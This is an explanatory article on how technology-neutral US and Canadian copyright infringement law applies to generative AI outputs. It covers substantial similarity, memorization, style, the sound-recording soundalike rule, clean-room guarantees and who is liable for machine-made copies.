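# Technology-neutral copyright infringement law and the difficulty of writing special rules for AI

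## Copyright infringement and technology neutrality

Copyright gives its owner the exclusive right to use an original work, such as a novel, song, photograph or computer program, in certain ways. It belongs at first to the author, who may sell or license it. Infringement is using the work in one of these reserved ways without permission or a defence. The definition is the same whether the infringer used a pencil, a photocopier or a generative AI system, which is software that produces new text, pictures, sound or video on request. Lawyers call this technology neutrality, meaning that a legal rule applies in the same way whatever tool or medium someone used.

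### What the owner controls

In the United States, the Copyright Act of 1976 gives the copyright owner the exclusive rights to reproduce the work, make derivative works from it (such as a translation, a sequel, or a film of the book), distribute copies to the public, and perform or display it publicly.

These rights cover only protected expression, meaning the particular words, images or sounds of a work. Section 102(b) of the Act (*Subject matter of copyright*) excludes ideas, procedures, processes, systems and methods of operation from copyright. For example, anyone may paint a lighthouse in a storm, but a painter's copyright covers the particular angle, light and arrangement in their painting.

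Copyright does not protect style. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, an overview for members of Congress last updated in November 2026, gives the example of an AI song that imitates the manner and voice of a living performer. The song may not infringe any copyright, because it copies no particular song's music or lyrics, although state laws on the use of a person's voice or likeness may still apply. However, a work can still infringe if it changes the details of what it copies. CALI's *Exclusive Rights of the Copyright Owner and Infringement*, a chapter of a law school casebook, describes a film that infringes by taking expressive elements from a play, even though the two differ in many ways. For copying that falls between general style and exact words, US courts decide how much is too much by testing for substantial similarity.

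Infringement also requires copying in fact, meaning the defendant must have drawn on the earlier work. Two photographers who separately take the same picture of a sunset do not infringe each other's copyrights. Fishman (2016) points out in *The Copy Process* that patent law is stricter, since a patent binds even someone who invents the same thing independently.

A direct infringer, the person who does the copying, can be liable without intending to infringe. The US statute defines an infringer as anyone who violates one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, and the definition does not mention state of mind. In 1976 a federal judge in New York held George Harrison liable for subconsciously copying the Chiffons' "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord". State of mind does affect damages. An owner who registered the work in time can ask for statutory damages, which are set per work and require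 no proof of loss. A court may award as much as $150,000 per work if the infringement was willful, or as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know they were infringing.

Fair use is the US defence that excuses some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market or value.

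### Training, outputs and authorship

A generative AI system is built on a model, which consists largely of numerical parameters called weights. In training, a developer runs the model over a huge collection of works and gradually adjusts the weights until the model's predictions, such as the next word of a sentence or the clean version of a noisy picture, fit the collection. A user then types a prompt, and the system produces an output. For example, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, prompted the image generator Midjourney with "a weasel on the first day of high school" and got a picture of one. Most outputs match no single training work, but some do because of memorization, which is a model's capacity to reproduce a training work exactly or nearly so. Memorization is most likely for works that appear many times in the collection.

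Lee and her co-authors divide the process from raw data to finished output into eight stages, and companies or users make choices throughout that may have legal consequences. Public debate tends to conflate three separate questions.

One question is whether a developer may train a model on copyrighted works without permission. The answer depends largely on fair use. Copyright owners have filed more than 150 US lawsuits against AI companies, generally over this question, according to a survey cited by the Congressional Research Service. Another question is whether a particular output infringes, as Disney and Universal allege of Midjourney's pictures of characters from the Star Wars, Frozen and Minions films. A third is whether an output can itself be copyrighted, so that the person who prompted it may stop others from copying it. US courts require a human author. A federal appeals court in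 Washington confirmed this in March 2025 when it ruled against Stephen Thaler, who had credited a picture to an AI program alone, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

Whether a model was trained lawfully, whether its output infringes, and whether that output can be copyrighted are separate questions. A lawfully trained model can still produce a near-copy of a film character, and that near-copy may infringe the studio's copyright even if it is too machine-made to have a copyright of its own. The tool also affects authorship in a way that it does not affect infringement. The US Copyright Office holds that, with current technology, a prompt alone gives users too little control to make them authors, though it accepts that photographers can be authors. An AI exception to the infringement test would affect whether outputs infringe but would not change the rules on training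 or authorship.

### Three things neutrality can mean

For outputs, the orthodox US position is that the process used to make a work does not affect whether it infringes. Fishman illustrates this with Ansel Adams's photograph *Autumn Moon*. Astronomers had worked out exactly where and when Adams took it, and on September 15, 2005, some 200 photographers gathered in Yosemite to photograph the moon during the four minutes, once in nineteen years, when it would return to the same place in the same phase. Their pictures took planning, travel and skill, but under the doctrine as courts state it, any that came close enough to the original would be treated the same as a digital duplicate made in a second. A federal appeals court said in a 1986 software case that the issue is whether the defendant copied the expression, "not how difficult it was to do the copying".

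Fishman thinks this is a mistake. Trade secret law already distinguishes between methods. A rival may work out the formula for Coca-Cola in a food laboratory but may not steal it. Fishman would have copyright courts consider method too, because laborious copying teaches skills and threatens the owner's market less than easy duplication does, and he finds that some judges already do so without saying so. He wrote before image generators were in wide use, but his reasoning would presumably count against them, since few ways of copying take less effort.

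"Technology neutrality" has several senses, which makes it harder to argue about. The Canadian scholar Carys Craig, in *Technological Neutrality*, quotes a description of the phrase as "motherhood and apple pie", something legislators favour but few define. Building on a classification by Bert-Jaap Koops, Craig distinguishes a handful of meanings, three of which matter for AI.

Technology neutrality can mean that the same legal test applies whichever tool the defendant used. US infringement doctrine is neutral in this sense.

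Technology neutrality can also mean equal results, so that equivalent uses end up with equivalent rights, costs and freedoms. A lawmaker may have to treat two technologies differently to achieve this. Craig says explicitly that different treatment can count as neutral where ignoring a technical difference would produce unequal outcomes. A person can therefore argue from neutrality for a special AI rule that favors either artists or users. One argument is that the old test rested on the assumption that imitation was slow and needed talent, so leaving it unchanged now strips artists of protection they used to have in practice. Another is that a painter knows which pictures she has studied, while the user of an image model does not know what was in the training collection, so the same test exposes the user to more risk.

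Technology neutrality can also mean drafting a law so that its wording still applies to later technology. In section 102(a) of the 1976 Act, Congress extended copyright to works in any tangible medium "now known or later developed", and it used the same phrase in defining a "copy". Nobody in 1976 had image generators in mind, but a file that one produces is a copy if it reproduces a protected work, with no amendment needed. Craig notes that American discussion of neutrality has stayed close to this sense. However, lasting wording also applies the 1976 view of what owners ought to control to new uses, whether or not that view suits them.

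### How the meanings collide: two Canadian cases

The three usually lead to the same result, but the Supreme Court of Canada has heard cases where they did not.

*Entertainment Software Association v. Society of Composers, Authors and Music Publishers* (2012), usually called *ESA v. SOCAN*, is a Supreme Court of Canada case about music in video games. Game publishers negotiated royalties for reproducing the music before they sold the games. Customers could buy a game on disc in a shop, order it by mail or download an identical copy. SOCAN, which collects royalties for composers and music publishers, wanted a further fee for downloads alone. It relied on the copyright owner's separate right "to communicate the work to the public by telecommunication", and the Copyright Board, the tribunal that sets such fees, agreed.

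The Court reversed by five votes to four. Justices Abella and Moldaver wrote for the majority that the internet was a "technological taxi" that delivered the same durable copy to the same customer, and that a second fee would impose a gratuitous cost on the more efficient method. They used the statute's history to interpret its wording. For more than fifty years, the right to communicate had been associated with performances and broadcasts, which leave the audience with no copy to keep. When Parliament replaced "radio communication" with "telecommunication" in 1988, it expanded the means of communicating without changing the nature of the right.

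Justice Rothstein, writing for the four dissenters, drew the opposite conclusion from the same amendment. He reasoned that Parliament had chosen broad wording to cover future technologies, that a download is a transmission by telecommunication in the ordinary sense of the words, and that reproduction and communication are independent rights that can both apply to a single act. If paying twice seemed unfair, the Board could divide one sum between the two rights. The majority thought this wasteful because a separate society would collect for each right.

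Both sides could claim to be neutral. The dissenters read the statute's lasting wording literally and wanted the communication right to apply to new transmissions as it had to old ones. The majority wanted people who download a work to pay the same as people who buy it in a shop. To achieve this, they accepted an odd-looking distinction in which streaming counts as communication and downloading does not, although both send packets of data over the same network. Craig defends the majority, arguing that extra income from downloads, with no counterpart for discs, is close to the opposite of neutrality.

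In a companion judgment issued the same day, the Court applied the principle of equal results to users' defences. SOCAN had argued that free song previews on music sites were unfair because of the total number customers streamed. The Court instead compared the length of each preview with the length of the full song, because counting the total would have penalised digital services merely for operating at scale. That reasoning is clearly relevant to complaints about the volume of AI outputs, although the Court was applying fair dealing, Canada's narrower counterpart to fair use, and was not deciding what counts as infringement.

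Three years later the public broadcaster CBC asked for the same treatment and lost on the main point. *CBC v. SODRAC* (2015) concerned the copies of music that a broadcaster makes only to get a finished programme on air. CBC already paid SODRAC, which licensed reproduction rights, for the right to put music into its programmes. It argued that these further copies were a by-product of the technology and that a neutral law would disregard them. Justice Rothstein now wrote for a majority of seven, which included Justice Moldaver, who had co-written the taxi passage.

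Sookman's *Technological neutrality, technological neutrality, technological neutrality* (2015) reports that the majority in the CBC case held that neutrality guides the reading of a statute but cannot displace its express terms. The Act covered CBC's incidental copies, and Parliament's exemptions for broadcasters did not extend to them. Neutrality did bear on the fee. Two users who get the same value from copies through different technologies should pay the same, and one who gets more value should pay more. Torys' *Supreme Court Reaffirms Technological Neutrality in Copyright Royalty Disputes* (2015) adds that CBC's digital system drew more value from incidental copies than its analog one had, which favoured a higher fee. But CBC had borne the risk and expense of the new system, and the copies were incidental to its broadcasts, which favoured a lower one. The Court sent the valuation back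 to the Board.

Justice Abella, one of two dissenters, thought the majority had abandoned what the Court decided in 2012. She considered digital broadcasting to be still broadcasting, and thought a technical step within it should no more trigger a new payment than delivering a parcel by taxi instead of on foot.

The 2015 majority in effect used two senses of neutrality: equal rules when deciding whether someone has infringed, and equal results when deciding what they owe. US courts can make a similar division in AI cases by applying the ordinary infringement test to an output and still considering the technology when they assess fair use or choose a remedy.

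In *Remarks on Technological Neutrality in Copyright Law as a Subject Matter Problem*, Drassinower tries to avoid the conflict by arguing that copyright protects only original expression, which is why an engraving can infringe a photograph despite being a physically different object. By the same logic, a copy that serves a purely technical purpose and conveys nothing to anybody does not use the work as a work. Drassinower's model is *Baker v. Selden* (1879), in which the US Supreme Court let a defendant copy the blank forms from a book on bookkeeping because he wanted them for keeping accounts, not for explaining the method. On this approach, CBC's incidental copies would fall outside copyright. The approach might also help an AI developer defend some of the copies made in training, but it offers little defence to someone whose image generator has produced a recognisable film character, because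 people look at that picture for what the original artist expressed.

In *SOCAN v. Entertainment Software Assn* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada again refused to require two royalties for downloads, after Parliament had amended the communication right and the Copyright Board had read the amendment as requiring both. "What matters is what the user receives, not how the user receives it," Justice Rowe wrote. But he qualified the principle, writing that courts should not favour or disfavour a technology "absent parliamentary intent to the contrary". Neutrality in this form is a presumption about how judges read statutes, so a legislature can enact a separate infringement rule for AI if it can draft one.

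## How a court decides whether an AI output infringes

Congress has enacted no separate infringement test for AI, so US judges apply the ordinary one to AI outputs. The classic statement of that test comes from *Arnstein v. Porter*, a 1946 decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, on a songwriter's claim that Cole Porter had stolen his tunes. The court split the claim into two parts, and later courts have kept that division. A copyright owner must prove that the defendant actually copied the work, and that the defendant took enough protected expression for the copying to be wrongful.

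Judges sometimes use the phrase "substantial similarity" for both parts. This causes confusion because courts use similarity both as evidence that the defendant copied and to judge whether the defendant took enough to infringe.

### Proving copying in fact

Few defendants admit to copying, so copyright owners usually rely on evidence that the defendant had access to the work, together with similarities that are hard to explain except by copying. Lawyers call these probative similarities, and they can involve material that nobody owns. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a telephone company had planted four fictitious entries in its directory, and all four turned up in a competitor's. This proved copying, but the company still lost in the Supreme Court because names and numbers in alphabetical order are not original expression.

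When two works are so alike that coincidence is not believable, courts may infer copying with little or no separate proof of access. But independent creation is lawful even when the result is identical. In the standard illustration, Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1936 that someone who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" and composed it anew "by some magic" would be an author.

The internet has made access easier to allege and less informative as evidence of copying. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, used to accept weaker similarity where the evidence of access was strong. It abandoned that sliding scale in a 2020 case about Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven", partly because almost any work is now available on demand. It went further in *Woodland v. Hill* (2025), a suit by a model who said the rapper Lil Nas X had imitated his Instagram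 photographs. The court held that putting a picture online does not by itself show that the defendant had a reasonable chance of seeing it. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Copyright's Big Year* (2026) describes the ruling as a tighter pleading standard for the age of social media algorithms.

A copyright owner may have better evidence against an AI developer than against a human artist. The Congressional Research Service suggests that an owner might show access by proving that the developer trained the program on the work. Developers seldom publish their training collections, but owners can sometimes see them in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence. Sony Music saw Udio's collection this way when it sued the company, whose service generates songs from text prompts, and then asked to add 30,442 recordings to the case. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony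 Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings* reports that the judge refused because document discovery was nearly over, which left 333 works in dispute. Udio's competitor Suno admitted in October 2026 that it built its models from millions of sound recordings and took training audio from YouTube, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026).

But training data has the same weakness as the internet when used as evidence of copying. In a 2024 article on style, Sobel notes that LAION, whose datasets the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion used, offers a collection of 5.85 billion captioned pictures. A model trained on that many pictures has had "access" to a large share of all the art online. Access then does little to single out one artist's work as the source, so the artist has to prove copying mostly through similarities between the works.

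### Taking protected expression

Once the owner has proved copying, the court disregards ideas, facts, and the stock elements expected in any work of its kind, such as a detective's trench coat, because copyright does not protect them. It then considers whether the defendant took a substantial part of what remains, judging both quality and quantity. A short passage can be enough if it is central to the work.

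Courts in the Second Circuit usually compare works as an ordinary observer would, noticing the overall impression and not looking for differences. In *Arnstein*, the court kept musical experts out of this part of the case, reasoning that composers earn their living from ordinary listeners. When a work mixes protected and unprotected material, the court applies the standard of a "more discerning" observer, who discounts the unprotected parts before comparing.

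The Ninth Circuit compares the works in two parts. The *extrinsic* part is objective. The court, often with expert help, breaks both works into elements such as plot, dialogue, composition or melody, discards the unprotected ones and compares the rest. If too little matches, the judge can end the case at that point. The jury decides the *intrinsic* part, which asks whether an ordinary reasonable audience would find the works substantially similar in their total concept and feel. It does this without expert help.

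Some Ninth Circuit judges doubt the intrinsic test. In *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, a photographer sued the tattoo artist Kat Von D over a tattoo based on his portrait of Miles Davis, and the jury found for her. The appeals court affirmed the verdict, but Debevoise & Plimpton report that separate concurring opinions sharply questioned the intrinsic test, which may lead a larger panel of the court to reconsider it. A jury does not explain why two pictures feel different, so an appeals court has little to review. Many AI companies face suits in California, so a change to the test would affect AI cases too.

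A copyright claim can fail even when two songs sound alike, because courts set aside elements that copyright does not protect. In March 2025 a New York judge ruled for Dua Lipa in a suit over her song "Levitating". According to the Media Law Resource Center, the judge accepted that a layperson might hear similarities between the songs but found that those similarities involved only unprotected elements.

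### The same fox, copied three ways

Suppose an illustrator publishes a picture book about a fox. The fox wears a yellow raincoat several sizes too big, has a notch in its left ear and carries fireflies in a jam jar with a checked lid. Three people then make posters for a village lantern festival. Ana, who owns the book, draws her fox in pencil. Ben scans a page, then flips the fox and changes the background in an image editor. Cara has never seen the book. She types "fox in a yellow raincoat holding a jar of fireflies" into an image model whose developer trained it on the book's pages. All three foxes come out looking alike, and very close to the illustrator's.

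| | Ana, by hand | Ben, in an image editor | Cara, with an image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the poster contain protected expression from the book? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best evidence of copying in fact | Her copy of the book, the notched ear and the checked lid | The scan on his computer | The book in the training collection, the notched ear and the checked lid |
| Has the maker seen the original? | Yes | Yes | No |
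| Would lack of intent be a defence to direct infringement? | No | No | No |

Comparing the poster with the page leads to the same result each time, because the court looks at the two pictures and not at how the later one was made. But the evidence of copying differs. The notched ear and the checked lid are especially strong evidence of copying in Cara's poster. Her prompt mentioned neither, so the model probably got them from the book.

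If Ana had invented the same fox without ever coming across the book, she would have a defence of independent creation. Cara would have much the same defence if the training collection had contained neither the book nor any copy or imitation of it. If their posters had shared with the book only the idea of a fox in a yellow raincoat, neither woman would infringe, because anyone may use that idea.

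Sobel (2024) argues in *Elements of Style* that copyright doctrine does not distinguish mechanical from intellectual reproduction. In Sobel's view, it therefore does not matter whether image generators are "collage machines" that mechanically reassemble other people's pictures, as critics say, or learn as people do, as defenders reply. A model learns to reproduce something from its training data, and the legal question is whether what it learns to reproduce is protected expression.

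### What judges have required of claims about AI outputs

Early plaintiffs tried to avoid this comparison by arguing that everything a model produces is an infringing derivative work, because the developer built the model out of their works. Courts rejected this argument. The law firm Finnegan describes two rulings from the federal court in northern California, *Andersen v. Stability AI* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, that dismissed some of the plaintiffs' claims and stressed that they had to allege outputs substantially similar to their works. The same court rejected the theory again in 2024, when novelists and the comedian Sarah Silverman sued OpenAI. Whitford (2026), in *US judges stay true to 'substantial similarity' test*, found in May 2026 that judges were still requiring substantial similarity. She adds that this helps defendants in two ways, because proof of infringing outputs could also damage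 their argument that training is fair use.

Plaintiffs who can point to particular outputs have done better. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, in New York, refused to dismiss authors' claims about ChatGPT's outputs. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Saul Ewing's *Class of Authors Can Pursue Copyright Infringement Claims Against OpenAI in SDNY* explains that the alleged use of the books was enough at this stage to show copying in fact, so most of the opinion was about similarity. Judge Stein examined ChatGPT's summaries of George R.R. Martin's fantasy novels, and IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) quotes his finding that one summary conveyed the novel's "overall tone and feel" by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes of the original".

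A person who writes a summary runs the same risk. In 1993 the Second Circuit held that a guidebook to the television series *Twin Peaks* infringed by retelling the episodes in detail.

Whether an AI summary infringes depends heavily on what it summarises. Cullen and Dykman's *AI Lawsuits Are Coming* notes that Judge Stein distinguished the fiction summaries from summaries of news, which might repeat only facts. Newspapers can still win if a chatbot takes their wording. In *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, publishers complained that Cohere's system produced verbatim passages, close paraphrases and summaries that readers could use in place of the articles. Cohere replied that the overlap consisted of facts. Naraghi's *Courts Decline to Short-Circuit AI Copyright Claims* reports that the court declined to set a fixed amount of copying as the threshold and let the claim proceed because the publishers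 alleged that the system closely tracked their articles' phrasing, structure and stylistic choices.

The *Hachette* case tested the same requirement on pictures. In June 2025 Robert Santora, a freelance artist who had designed covers for the romance and thriller novelist Sandra Brown, sued her publisher, Hachette Book Group, alleging that it had used AI to make later covers out of his. He pointed to Brown's name in large sans-serif letters and to a "streamlined look and feel" that her earlier covers had lacked. Farella Braun + Martel's *Romancing the AI* points out that copyright doesn't protect a big font or a sleek, modern look, and that romance covers share many conventions. Santora would therefore have to show that Hachette had taken an original combination, such as a specific layout, colour arrangement and placement of type.

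In July 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed Santora's claims against Hachette. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that he had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the accused covers. He had to show this even though he alleged that Hachette had used AI. The words "for now" in the headline suggest that he may get another chance.

Authors who accuse other humans lose for the same reason. Lynne Freeman claimed that Tracy Wolff's series of vampire novels copied her unpublished manuscript. As Loeb & Loeb's *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney* (2026) explains, there was no evidence that Wolff had seen the drafts, but the New York court assumed both access and probative similarity so that it could go straight to protected expression. Freeman still lost, because what the books had in common was tropes and stock elements. A plaintiff suing over AI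 output might hope to prove access and probative similarity from training data, but assuming both did not help Freeman.

### Characters and the Midjourney case

Image models most clearly risk infringing when they depict film and cartoon characters. US courts can protect a character separately from any one film or drawing if it is distinctive enough and keeps recognisable traits from one appearance to the next. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit applied this rule to protect the Batmobile, which had changed shape over the years but remained a high-tech, bat-themed crime-fighting car. An output can therefore infringe without matching any frame of a film, and a new picture of a well-known character on a beach may be enough.

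Disney and Universal sued Midjourney over its pictures of characters such as the Minions. The studios chose examples that favour them, because copying in fact is hard to dispute when the user's prompt names the character, and a recognisable picture of the character is strong evidence that the output contains protected expression. The Congressional Research Service still listed the case as pending in mid-November 2026, so the court has not yet decided how the ordinary test applies to Midjourney's pictures.

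### Users who have never seen the original

Cara, with her festival poster, is in a more awkward position than someone who asks for a Minion. She did not name the book and had no way of knowing that the model's developer had trained on it. The rule on subconscious copying, under which George Harrison lost, at least assumed that the defendant had once heard the song. Cara has no forgotten memory of the fox. Yet direct infringement does not require intent, so a court could hold her liable for a resemblance she could not have recognised. (Whether she, the company or both should answer for the picture is a separate matter, for the next section.)

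In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2026, first released in 2025), Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, writes that no feasible, general method lets a user tell with confidence whether an output infringes. He suggests that strict liability may therefore sometimes be unjust, and tries to define mathematically what a developer could promise to a careful user.

His model is clean-room design, which companies use to make a compatible product without copying a competitor's. One group describes what the competitor's product does. A second group, which has never seen the product, builds a new one from the description alone. Any similarity must then come from independent creation.

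Cohen turns this into a thought experiment in which a copyrighted work and everything derived from it are removed from the training data, the model is retrained, and the same user works with the retrained model. If she would still be likely to produce something close to the work, for example because she typed out its first chapter and asked for more, she is at fault. If she would almost never do so, she is blameless. A training method gives "clean-room" protection if every blameless user also has only a small chance of copying with the real model.

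He then proves that a known technique can provide this. Differential privacy is a way of training, usually by adding random noise, that ensures the finished model would be nearly the same whichever single item the developer had left out. A number written ε measures how much difference remains, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. Roughly, Cohen's result is

*chance of copying with the real model* ≤ *e*^ε × β × *N*

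where β is the user's chance of copying in the clean room and *N* is the number of copyrighted works to which the training collection gives access.

The bound is weak for large collections. Cohen uses ε = 5 and *N* = 200,000 as an illustration, which makes the multiplier about 30 million. He conjectures that a conscientious user could keep β down to one in a million or one in a billion. The bound on the risk is about 3 per cent at one in a billion, but at one in a million it is far above 100 per cent and so guarantees nothing. Cohen calls the result mostly of theoretical interest.

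It also requires that the collection contain at most one item derived from any given copyrighted work, so the collection could include an album cover or a parody of it but not both. This is hard to achieve because famous works appear online in many copies and someone would have to know which items derive from which. Cohen accepts that cleaning the data this thoroughly is unrealistic for the largest models.

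Cohen's definition also faces a legal objection, which Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann raised against an earlier mathematical proposal called near access-freeness. They pointed out that it is no defence to say you would have copied the work from somewhere else if you had not copied it from the plaintiff. Courts decide what happened, whereas Cohen's definition depends on what would have happened with a different model. He says explicitly that it is not an absolute shield against liability. Its practical use may be in contracts, since it gives developers and customers a principled way to divide the blame, and Cohen proposes an indemnification policy for that purpose.

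### When similar prompts give similar pictures

Suppose a fourth person, Dev, publishes a poster that looks like Cara's. Cara accuses him of copying her. He says he had never seen her poster and had typed a similar request into the same model.

Lemley (2024), in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, argues that similarity is poor evidence in such a dispute. He imagines two people asking Midjourney for an impressionist-style painting of penguins having a picnic at a beach. Their pictures will differ because the program starts from a random number each time, but they will probably resemble each other because both people asked for the same idea and the same model rendered it. Neither person contributed the details that a court would normally compare.

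Lemley adds that even identical prompts prove little, because a prompt is so short that two people may well think of it independently. Prompts are also usually private, so one user rarely has access to another's. He concludes that when works come from a model, courts should rely much more on access and much less on similarity, and that someone who can show they never saw the earlier prompt should win even if the outputs match closely. Lemley, a Stanford law professor, was representing Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in copyright suits when he wrote this, and he says the views are his own.

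His argument applies mainly to disputes between users, and few of those could currently reach a US court. Cara only typed a prompt, so under the Copyright Office's view of authorship she probably has no copyright to enforce against Dev. To have one, she would need to have added something of her own, such as substantial repainting.

The argument weakens the illustrator's claim against Cara much less. The illustrator drew the fox herself, and its notched ear is in her book regardless of what Cara typed. But Lemley's caution is sound where an output resembles the book only in features the model would give any fox in a raincoat, because the likeness may come from thousands of other pictures in the training collection.

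The prompt can also be evidence against the user. Lemley cites experiments in which ChatGPT, asked for a story about children at a school for wizards, produced nothing much like *Harry Potter*. When given the first paragraph of the first book instead, it reproduced several pages almost word for word. The pages alone would show a court that copying happened, but the prompt would also show that the user elicited it by supplying the book's opening.

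### Similarity of style

Infringement is harder to decide when a user asks for a picture "in the style of" a living artist, because the output may not match any single work. Sobel gives the example of Hollie Mengert, an illustrator in the animation industry. In 2022 a Reddit user fine-tuned Stable Diffusion (trained it further) on 32 of her illustrations and posted the resulting model for others to download. The model's pictures had different compositions from hers but looked very much like her work.

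Sobel thinks the common claim that copyright does not protect style is at best meaningless and probably wrong. "Style" can mean a whole genre, such as anime, which nobody owns. It can also mean a particular set of choices about line, colour, proportion and light. Each of those choices may be unprotected on its own, but courts do protect original combinations of unprotected elements. In that narrower sense, Sobel says, some of what people call style is copyrightable some of the time.

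Some case law supports him. In 1987 a New York judge held that the film poster for *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover showing the world as a Manhattanite sees it, and described style as "one ingredient of 'expression'". But the poster had also copied details of Steinberg's buildings and layout, so the case does not show that copying style alone would infringe.

Sobel also argues that protectable expression may span several works. The Second Circuit took a similar approach in 1998, when it treated the whole of *Seinfeld* as a single work and held that a trivia book about the series infringed. If a court did the same for Mengert's 32 illustrations, an output could infringe the group without closely matching any one of them. That would extend the 1998 approach considerably, since *Seinfeld* had continuous characters and stories and a portfolio of illustrations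 may not.

His account also explains why these cases are hard to predict. Judges are supposed to break a picture into elements and also respond to it as a whole, but many say they cannot dissect pictures. Style is the quality most easily lost when a picture is broken into elements. Image models are very good at reproducing style, so they tend to produce the kind of similarity that the test handles worst. Santora's complaint about the "look and feel" of book covers was of this type and failed at the first attempt.

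Sobel says he is describing the law, not recommending it, and that there are powerful arguments for narrower protection. On his account, the general rule remains that style as such is free to use, and a copyright owner must still identify expression that someone took. Later sections discuss whether Congress should protect style directly.

### Imitating a sound recording

For sound recordings, Congress distinguished copying from imitation in the statute itself. Crowell & Moring's *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits* explains that recorded music usually carries two copyrights. One covers the musical composition, meaning the melody, harmony and any lyrics. The other covers the sound recording, a particular performance captured on tape or in a file.

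Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act limits the copyright in a sound recording. The owner can stop others from duplicating the actual sounds in the recording, directly or indirectly, and from remixing or altering them. But the right does not cover a new recording made entirely of other sounds, "even though such sounds imitate or simulate those in the copyrighted sound recording". A band may therefore hire a singer who sounds exactly like the original and copy every drum fill. It needs a licence for the song, but the owner of the old recording has no copyright claim. According to the committee report on the 1976 Act, this holds even when a performer tries to simulate another's performance as exactly as possible.

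Suno and Udio built part of their defence on section 114(b) after the major record labels sued them in 2024. They argued that their systems generate new sounds rather than stitching samples together, so an output that resembles a famous recording is a lawful soundalike. The labels had described outputs that closely resembled well-known songs, but mainly as evidence of what the companies had trained on. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* reports that, in the case against Suno, the labels say they are not currently alleging that the outputs infringe, unless discovery shows that these "directly or indirectly recapture" parts of their recordings. That wording closely follows section 114(b). The labels have therefore concentrated on training, where Suno relies on fair use. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*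 (2026) reports that the court had not ruled on that defence at the end of October 2026.

Independent musicians have challenged the outputs directly. The country artist Tony Justice and others filed a proposed class action against Suno in June 2025. In its brief in response, Suno (2025) identified their claim about outputs as the main difference from the labels' suit and asked the court to dismiss that claim under section 114(b). On August 20, 2026, Judge F. Dennis Saylor let the claim continue. MLex's *Suno narrows AI music claims in US* (2026) notes that Suno had also argued that the plaintiffs had not plausibly pleaded any outputs "substantially similar" to their songs.

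The ruling only lets the claim go forward and does not establish that any output infringes. The plaintiffs own copyrights in songs as well as recordings, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026), and section 114(b) gives Suno no defense for the songs. An output that reproduces a melody or a verse can infringe the composition even if the sound itself is newly generated. A Munich court reached a similar result under German law on July 31, 2026, in a case brought by GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers. The court held Suno liable for giving users protected songs through its outputs, according to CMS's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Case Tracker*, though the judgment is not final.

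Section 114(b) is also less clear for a model than for a human band. A cover musician listens to the old record and then plays an instrument, so every sound on the new recording has a new physical source. A music model also generates a new file, but it uses weights that its developer adjusted on the old recordings. Suno's reading seems right for most outputs, since the sounds are new even if the style is not, but it is weaker for memorized ones. If a model generated a few seconds of audio that matched a recording almost exactly, down to the singer's breath and the tape hiss, the owner could fairly say that the system had indirectly recaptured the actual sounds. Suno would reply that no sample passed from one file to the other. The provision does not specify how close a generated sound must be before it stops being an imitation, because in 1976 a near-perfect match could only mean that somebody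 had duplicated the recording.

The neutrality of the ordinary test also reaches its limit here. A tribute band and a music generator have the same freedom to imitate a recording, just as Ana and Cara face the same comparison between poster and page. But the court still has to find out whether the new work came from the old one. It can ask a band's musicians, but for a model it may need the training data, the prompt and an expert on how the system works.

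## Who is liable, and whether the model is itself a copy

Suppose the illustrator proves that Cara's festival poster takes protected expression from her picture book. She still has to decide whom to sue, because Cara typed ten words and a company's servers drew the fox. The Copyright Act does not settle who is reproducing a work when one person requests a copy and another person's machine makes it. If the company's model can draw her fox on request, the illustrator may also have a broader claim that the model is itself a copy of her drawings, and that the company infringed before Cara typed anything.

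### Who made the copy

US judges first dealt with automatic copying in cases involving internet providers. In the mid-1990s Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister, posted church texts to an online discussion group. Netcom, which connected the bulletin board he used to the internet, automatically copied his messages, as it did everyone's, and the owners of the texts sued it for direct infringement. In 1995 Judge Ronald Whyte ruled that Netcom had not directly infringed. He wrote that copyright imposes strict liability, but there should still be "some element of volition or causation", which is missing where someone else merely uses the defendant's system to make a copy. Without that requirement, every server that relayed Erlich's posts would have infringed.

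In copyright law, "volition" is closer to cause than to intent. A person who photocopies a poem, mistakenly believing that its copyright has expired, acts with volition and infringes. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit equated the requirement with proximate causation, meaning that the defendant must be the direct cause of the copying.

The Second Circuit applied the requirement to a remote video recorder in 2008. Cablevision, a cable company, let customers record programmes on its servers instead of on a box at home. Studios and networks said Cablevision was making the copies, but the court held that the customer who pressed "record" made them. It compared Cablevision to a shop that lets customers use its photocopiers. The court distinguished asking a shop employee to copy a book, in which case the shop makes the copy, from using a machine that carries out commands automatically.

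On this reasoning, an AI company can argue that Cara made the poster, because its system also responds automatically to commands. But a Cablevision customer picked a programme and got that programme, whereas Cara did not pick the book, and the notched ear and the checked lid came from the model.

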